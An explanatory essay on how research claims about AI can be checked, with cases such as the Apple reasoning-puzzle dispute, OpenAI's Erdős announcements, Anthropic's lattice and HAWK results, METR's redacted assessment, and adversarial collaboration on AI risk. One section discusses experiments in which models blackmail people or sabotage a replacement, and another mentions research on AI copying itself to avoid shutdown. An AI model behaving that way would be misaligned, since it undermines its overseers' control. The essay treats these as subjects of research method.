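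A widely shared post on X claimed that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". The post generalized about reasoning from a few models' failures on hard versions of four puzzles. It left out the medium versions, where writing out the reasoning had helped.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Its listed authors were "C. Opus" (Anthropic's model Claude Opus) and Alex Lawsen, a researcher. Enthusiasts shared it as a refutation. Lawsen then explained in a post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. This embarrassed people who had cited it without checking, but starting as a joke does not by itself make its argument wrong.

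The reply was right about one of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers as failures. This can't explain all the bad results, because a model also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

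The reply also objected that models had run out of space to write their answers. This is true of the tallest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), a full answer for fifteen disks takes over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where a full answer takes roughly 2,500 to 10,000 tokens.

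A better objection is that one wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will get all 255 moves right in only about 8% of attempts. A model can therefore score near zero because it makes occasional mistakes, which is a real weakness but a different one from being unable to reason. Lawsen and Claude also reported that models could write a short program that solved the puzzle. That suggests the models had learned the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out by themselves.

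Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles and published the results in July 2025 as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs, so the defenders of AI had been largely right about that puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them answer a few moves at a time, which largely supported the critics.

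The critics' point about the tower soon became much weaker. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that an AI system had solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the system the method, so it didn't have to discover a strategy. They also split the job into single moves and had copies of a small language model vote on each one. Still, the result showed that engineers could work around the slips models make over a long task. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Anyone who still cites Apple's puzzles as proof that AI can't reason is stretching a result about the models of early 2025.

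### Where the exaggeration starts

Researchers often blame journalists for exaggeration. Petroc Sumner and colleagues tested this claim in a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*. They compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release didn't |
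|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that much of the exaggeration in news stories was already in the universities' press releases. Their study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, because press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same findings. They also found no evidence that exaggerating won the universities more coverage.

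Rachel Adams and colleagues tested more careful wording in a randomised trial published in 2019. They worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases and suggested changes to some of them, such as a headline that claimed no more than the evidence supported. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had proposed such changes and 52% when they hadn't. The difference was small, partly because press offices didn't always accept the changes and some of the other press releases were already careful.

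When Adams and colleagues instead compared press releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% for careful ones and 32% for the rest. That comparison is less reliable because the groups were no longer random. Careful wording did not seem to reduce news coverage, since 55% of press releases were covered both when the researchers had proposed such wording and when they had not. In related experiments, Lewis Bott and colleagues found that readers were no less interested in news stories that included caveats.

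AI researchers often promote their papers on social media without going through a press office, and companies announce their own results. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions. The Apple team's title, *The Illusion of Thinking*, claims much more than that some models fail at long puzzles, which gave some encouragement to readers who overstated the finding. METR, by contrast, listed the claims its study didn't support, but people made them anyway, perhaps because the list was in an appendix and was easier to miss than the number in the headline.

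### What an author can control

In an article on how it communicates research, METR (2025) explains that before publishing, its staff considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising how badly developers had judged AI's effect, since the evidence for that was stronger. They decided against it because they might be wrong about AI themselves. Many of them expected rapid progress, and their earlier research pointed that way, so emphasising a more comfortable result over an awkward one could have misled people.

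METR's researchers also expected the main chart to circulate without the paper, so they put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of people and tasks in its title and subtitle. They had learned to do this from an earlier METR paper, which measured the length of software tasks that AI could complete. Many readers had taken its results to apply to tasks of every kind, although the paper discussed that limitation at length.

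The title is the part of a paper that most people see. METR's title specifies "early-2025 AI" and "experienced open-source" developers, which makes it dull but hard to misuse. The title of Apple's paper states a conclusion without mentioning that the models were tested on puzzles.

The first sentence of a summary should still be true when somebody copies it on its own. For METR's trial, it could be "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer (2% to 39%) on familiar projects when they could use AI." This gives the number with its date, uncertainty and the people it describes, so anyone who wants to drop one of these has to edit the sentence. It also puts the direction of the effect into words, which would have prevented the confusion over the minus sign in the update.

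Research on AI also needs an expiry note because the tools change quickly. METR called its result a snapshot but didn't say how long it would be useful. It could have added: "These results describe tools available from February to June 2025. After December 2025, look for a newer measurement before citing them." Fortune and Sina might have ignored such a note, but their readers could have checked the date.

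## Making a result checkable by people who distrust its authors

Careful wording helps readers who believe an author's numbers, but not those who think the author is dishonest or self-deceived. Those readers need a way to check the result without taking the author's word for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the logic in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But an expert's opinion is evidence only because experts tend to hold opinions that have good arguments behind them. Once a listener has the whole argument and has checked it, the speaker's reputation adds nothing. If H is the claim, A the fully checked argument and S the source:

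**P(H | A, S) = P(H | A)**

An argument that readers can check for themselves *screens off* its source. If a reader who trusts a company and one who distrusts it could both watch its security test instead of reading its report, they would give the result the same likelihood ratio. Any remaining disagreement would come from their priors, not from what they think of the company.

Yudkowsky admitted that an expert's authority always carries some weight, because the expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out. There is also a practical limit, since few readers can check everything. Most people have to rely on somebody else to follow a proof in algebraic number theory.

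Relying on a checker still helps a great deal. Suppose a trusting reader gives a company's proof a 90% chance of being correct, and a wary reader gives it 30%. A mathematician then reads it. She would spot a fatal error 95% of the time and would never reject a correct proof. If she finds nothing wrong, the trusting reader should go to 99% and the wary one to 90%. If a second, equally careful mathematician also approves it, and had the same 95% chance of catching an error the first one missed, the wary reader should reach 99% too. He has to trust the mathematicians but not the company. The second mathematician's approval adds less if she relied on the first one's notes.

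### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Decoder reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", and Weil's post soon disappeared. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

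In *Erdosgate*, Marcus blamed the excitement on "people believing what they want to believe". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had made a similar announcement and then said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus said he knew nobody who accepted this excuse. But his article contains some evidence for Bubeck, an earlier post from 11 October saying that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years before. Bubeck seems to have known what the model had done and described it carelessly.

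On 20 May 2026 OpenAI made a much bigger claim, that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). He had proposed that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

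This time nine mathematicians, including Bloom, had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says OpenAI approached them privately but wasn't directly involved in their writing.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI released | Posts on X | The proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning |
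| Role of outside experts | Bloom objected after the posts appeared | Nine mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement |
| Earlier work | The solutions were already in print | No earlier disproof came to light, but the model had failed to credit similar ideas |
| What happened next | OpenAI's researchers admitted their mistake | Will Sawin, one of the nine, proved a stronger result |

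Someone who distrusts OpenAI can still accept the disproof. The original proof gave no value for δ, and Sawin worked through every step of the argument to show that δ could be 0.014. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia to join OpenAI. That might be a reason to discount his description of the proof as "really impressive", but it is no reason to doubt the proof, which other people can read.

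Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could not check how much the model did alone and had to take OpenAI's word for it. Marcus argued that the proof was "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch considered this objection in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) and sided with the nine mathematicians because he trusted them. They are excellent judges of the proof, but they depended largely on OpenAI to know who produced it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the model's role than it seems.

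OpenAI also said that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many. It published the model's success rate on this problem with different amounts of computing, but not the number of other problems the model had failed to solve. Google DeepMind was more open about its system, which solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, each success would have cost about $12,000. Failures on other problems don't affect whether a proof is correct, but a model that solves one problem in five is far more useful than one that solves one in 500.

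### A ladder of checkability

AI companies have published results with very different amounts of support. The table orders results by how much trust in the company they require, from least to most.

| What outsiders get | Case | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Anthropic's lattice results, November 2026 | That the formal statement means what the summary says |
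| Code that anyone can run | Anthropic's attack on HAWK, July 2026 | Estimates for versions too strong to attack in practice |
| An outside panel's opinion | Cryptographers' assessment of the lattice results | The panel's judgment, and Anthropic's account of its failed attacks |
| A report by an outsider with private access | METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic redacted |
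| The company's word | Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 | Nearly everything |

The lattice results concern a type of cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a checker verifies every step. A reader has to trust only the checker and the translation of the claim into Lean, not Anthropic or the Claude model that found the proofs.

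A machine-checked proof can still be unimportant, or easy to misunderstand. Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack whose running time grows much more slowly than experts had thought possible as one parameter, *n*, increases. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI had broken the new US encryption standards, which use the same type of lattice. Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks before publication, and a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) why that would be wrong. The standards keep *n* at 256 and increase security by raising a different parameter. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so it is much worse than the attacks already known. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions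 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography.

The panel did not dismiss the attack either. It expected improvements soon and advised organisations to use the highest security level they could. It also advised standards bodies to approve a wider variety of designs.

Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attacks on another kind of lattice system, which lacks the structure that the new attack exploits. The panel called this "meaningful evidence" that those systems are secure. Lean can verify that an attack works but not that somebody looked hard for one and failed. A week of searching by one model is much weaker evidence than months of searching by thousands. The panel therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

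Running code can be as convincing as reading a proof. HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review before Anthropic's Mythos model found a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented the attack as a substantial advance that affected no system in use. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), users can generate fresh HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them. A doubter can therefore try it on a key that Anthropic has never seen. Attacking the larger versions remains impractical, so nobody can confirm the estimates for them by running the code.

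HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to hope that the attack would fail. Qtonic Quantum, an industry newsletter, reports that the scheme was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June. Their acceptance is stronger evidence that the attack works than praise from a friend of Anthropic would be.

A result is hardest to check when the company reporting it asks people to take its word. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. That is sensible if the weaknesses are real, since publishing the details could help attackers, but a company that was exaggerating could give the same reason. The companies had reported the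 weaknesses to the US government, which gave the claim some outside support by referring to them when it urged a faster move to newer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is probably expensive.

A company that must keep its findings secret for now can still make its claim checkable later. It could publish a *hash* of the findings, a short string of characters computed from the document. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but changing one word would produce a different string. Once secrecy is no longer necessary, the company can release the document and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. This would stop the company from quietly improving the findings in the meantime, though it wouldn't show today's readers that they are correct.

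### METR's redacted assessment

Between August and October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

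METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who trusts only the published evidence can therefore accept that progress has probably sped up but remain unsure by how much.

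METR's access was still valuable because it allowed a criticism that nobody who had seen only the public version of Anthropic's report could have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. That is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

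How much weight METR's conclusion deserves depends on how far METR can be trusted. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. He points out that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. One member of the assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

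But METR does criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't. An evaluator that approved everything would deserve no more trust than the company. METR's record of criticism is a reason to trust its reports more than that, though readers can't tell from it whether friendship or fear of losing access softened them.

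In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, although he wanted fewer and suggested that Congress see the full version. He belongs to the alarmed camp and had already expected a speedup of this size. Readers like him can apply the reversal test by asking whether they would have been as willing to accept redactions in a report that found no speedup.

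Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for a stricter standard in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie but should not have to trust their scientific judgment.

She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came close to this standard, although METR had not shared its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment falls further short, because readers can't see most of the key evidence behind its conclusion.

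### Who found the CRISPR-like system?

Checking that a discovery is real doesn't settle who made it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN story, reported that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

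Other biologists can look for the same pattern in the DNA, and if they find it, Anthropic's reputation has no bearing on whether it exists. But Anthropic also claimed that Claude had led the discovery, and the DNA can't show whether that is true. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times, reports the company's statements that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If both statements are true, the two groups may have noticed the same thing independently. To test Mestre's suspicion, an outsider would need the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents. Dated drafts from his team in Copenhagen would show what it knew and when.

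### Experiments on how models behave

No program can verify a claim about a model's behaviour the way Lean verifies a proof, because the model may act differently each time and people have to decide what counts as blackmail or sabotage. Researchers can still give doubters much more to check than a percentage.

Researchers can start by releasing their prompts, code and transcripts. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail experiment, which made it easier for others to rerun the scenario. With the transcripts, a doubter could grade a random sample without knowing which model or condition each one came from. Later models may train on a published scenario and learn to pass the test. To reduce this risk, researchers can publish some scenarios and give the rest privately to a critic. Companies also have to keep old models available, or nobody will be able to repeat the experiment.

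Control conditions let readers see what caused a model's behaviour. If a model sabotages its replacement, the researchers should also report what it does in the same scenario without a replacement.

The number of scenarios the researchers tried matters just as much. Suppose they write 200 scenarios, and a model blackmails someone in 96% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 199. The rate is 96% in the scenario that makes the news and about 0.5% across all of them. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will badly misjudge the model.

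*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that researchers can't later change what they count as success. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later trials, which had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

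Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour can't plan everything, because they often don't know what they will find. They could search freely until they have an example showing that a behaviour can occur, then preregister a new set of scenarios, the number of runs and the grading rules before estimating how often it occurs.

A replication is most persuasive when it comes from someone who expected it to fail, especially if they said so beforehand. For example, readers learned far more from Google DeepMind's own version of Palisade's shutdown experiment than they would have from another argument about Palisade's motives.

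### Do open practices make people trust research?

Publishing a study's data, materials and code doesn't reliably make readers trust it more. Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) studied whether Germans trusted research more when scientists did this. A survey of 504 people suggested that they did, but an experiment with 588 others gave weaker, less consistent support. The researchers also tested whether openness made up for the trust a study loses when a private company funds it, and found no evidence that it did. This is discouraging for AI companies that hope to win over skeptics by publishing their data.

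Other results are no more encouraging. Sarahanne Field and colleagues (2020) tested whether preregistration made academics trust a finding more. They had to exclude 68% of the completed responses, largely because participants had missed the details that differed between versions, and the results from the remaining 209 people were inconclusive. Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate. Telling them about reforms such as greater transparency did not significantly restore their trust, though the studies could have missed a small effect.

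These experiments mostly tested whether people respond to hearing that a study is open. A reader who distrusts a company has little reason to trust its promise that the data are available, since a fraud could make the same promise. News that a critic examined the data and found the result sound should change that reader's mind. Even before such a check, readers could reasonably give openness some credit, because researchers with something to hide have a reason to avoid it. In a 2011 study of 49 psychology papers, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found more statistical reporting errors in those whose authors had been unwilling to share their data.

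### The results a company doesn't publish

Even perfect checking covers only what a company releases. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) showed how misleading selective release can be by comparing medical journals with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared as if they were positive, and only 3 appeared as failures or doubtful results. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

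Checking the published papers against their data might have exposed the 11 misleading ones, but it could not have revealed the 22 that were missing. Turner and his colleagues could count the missing ones only because companies had to tell the FDA about their trials before running them.

AI companies have no comparable register. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it offers evaluators deep access instead. But Anthropic can decide what evaluators examine. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

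A company could give an evaluator a list of its planned safety tests before running them, and let the evaluator publish how many the company completed, abandoned and kept private. The company could keep dangerous details secret, and outsiders would still know how many results were missing.

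## Agreeing on tests with opponents before the results are in

Even if an AI company registered all its safety tests in advance, critics could say afterwards that it had run the wrong ones. That complaint is harder to make if the critics helped design the tests. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who expect opposite results plan a study together, write down their predictions, and publish the outcome jointly.

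The psychologist Cory Clark, who also led the experiments on readers offended by research, promotes the method with Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. They and their colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* that open data and similar reforms still let researchers choose definitions that protect their own theory, a choice that an opponent is likely to notice.

### How it works

These steps combine Clark's advice, from slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), with the protocol that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

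1. Each side describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description.
2. Together they look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change at least one side's view of the larger dispute.
3. They agree on a study that would answer it, and choose an arbiter whom both trust to settle arguments and keep the data.
4. Each side tells the arbiter what it predicts, which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
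5. They publish together, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side pulls out, the arbiter can publish with the other and explain what happened.

Mellers and colleagues thought the method was new. The psychologist Edwin Locke then told them that he had worked in much the same way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, as an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges.

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a problem involving Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. People estimated how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, or bank tellers and active feminists. They often gave a higher number for the second description, although it can't be higher. Kahneman thought they were judging by how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean both groups added together,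 as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted the effect would disappear if the description read "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted it would remain.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated job on the form | Experiment 2: none | Experiment 3: five unrelated descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
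| Bank tellers "and are" active feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig proposed removing the unrelated job, and the effect vanished. Kahneman then proposed adding several unrelated descriptions and asking people to rank them all first, and the effect returned. Either man could have published only the experiment that supported him and claimed to be right. Because they worked together, readers learned that whether the effect appeared depended on what else was on the form, though the two still disagreed about why. According to FORRT, a database of replications, a 2021 repeat found the effect for Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation.

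### Why the predictions come first

Once people have seen a result, they can usually find a reason to discount it. Predictions made beforehand limit this, because each side has to decide how much a result would count before knowing whether it will be welcome.

Suppose a danger skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model would sabotage its operators. She expects an agreed test to catch it doing so with a probability of 10%, and says that this would raise her estimate to 30%. A clean result must then lower her estimate to about 2.2%, because her present estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two possible later ones:

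**10% × 30% + 90% × 2.2% ≈ 5%**

If she says a clean result would leave her at 5%, her numbers are inconsistent. If she says neither result would change her estimate, she has admitted that the test is no use to her, and she can't fairly cite it when the result supports her view.

Predictions also discourage overclaiming, because both sides have to agree beforehand on what each result would show. A booster couldn't persuade a capability skeptic to agree that a trial of 16 programmers would reveal AI's effect on the whole economy.

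### Forecasts that somebody scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The AI experts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction this century much higher than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

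By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported the probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did.

| What AI did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
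| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they probably all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real ratio is much smaller.

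Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends.

People who forecast more accurately were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who forecast badly. So people who doubt the danger can't use the tournament to show that alarmed people are poor forecasters, nor does the experts' better record on AI progress show that the alarmed camp is right about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

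Superforecasters seem to have responded to the evidence since then. The institute runs a separate panel that rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that over nine months superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2047, was three years earlier than the experts'.

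Both groups may still be too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos could already do this for tasks of just over three hours.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why the tournament had changed so few minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

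| Median | Danger skeptics | Alarmed participants |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

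The participants' arguments explain only part of this small movement. Six of the alarmed participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them worry more. The alarmed participants would worry less if years went by without one. Yet in a typical pair of one skeptic and one alarmed participant, the risk estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and by the participants' own numbers, learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1.2 points on average. The skeptics' best cruxes tended to concern lethal technologies and AI systems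 that seek power, while the alarmed participants' tended to concern progress in aligning AI with human values.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the two groups changed their views so little, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. The figures for the next 1,000 years suggest that much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would often develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

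Another reason is that they started from very different priors. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the alarmed participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. If both groups accepted evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 8, the skeptics would go from 0.10% (odds of 1 to 999) to 0.8%, and the alarmed participants from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 73%. The gap between them would nearly triple, even though they agreed on the strength of the evidence.

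Motivated reasoning may also have played a part, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, but their study was not designed to test for it. Each group said that one of the most informative signs would be whether its own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Different priors and expectations about timing can explain most of their findings without motivated reasoning. The study had 22 participants, some chosen through the organisation that paid for the project, so the results may not apply to the wider debate.

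A single percentage may also exaggerate the disagreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The same person might put the chance of rolling a star at one in six if they count only the certain side, and at four in six if they also count the possible ones. Two people with the same knowledge of AI might likewise give different percentages if one reports what the evidence supports and the other what it can't rule out.

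### What the disagreement consists of

Field's survey points to ignorance as a possible cause. 63% of the experts he surveyed had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the theory from the dispute about shutdown, or knew only its name. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

A survey can't show whether ignorance causes the lack of concern. Field's recruitment may also have contributed to the pattern, since most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, whose members were probably both worried and well read. Ignorance can't explain much of the 2023 dispute either, because both sides knew the arguments.

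Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from podcast interviews. They judged that 82% of the pairs about extinction contradicted each other, but only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. The arguments about extinction were mainly about forecasts and causes, so future evidence could in principle settle them.

Other disputes about AI are mainly about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cites reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the benefit she is trying to measure, so a larger trial wouldn't help them agree. Heterodox Academy warns in its guide, *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, that the method works less well for disputes about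 values, or when the two sides don't accept the same kinds of evidence.

Opponents sometimes find that they have little to test. In April 2025, two widely read essays made opposite predictions about AI. *AI 2027* describes how AI could transform the world within years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that its effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did. That July, some of their authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, they and their co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement. They agreed that AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks yet still fail at booking a flight in 2029, that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems.

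But opponents can agree and both be wrong. The statement says that AI will probably be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Six months after the statement, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points on a plane, so the forecast already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics.

The two groups said they were working on measurements to help show whose picture of the future was right. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have since joined other researchers in a project called CRUX. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI long, messy, real tasks and studying a few attempts closely, because benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice.

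### An audience that changed its mind

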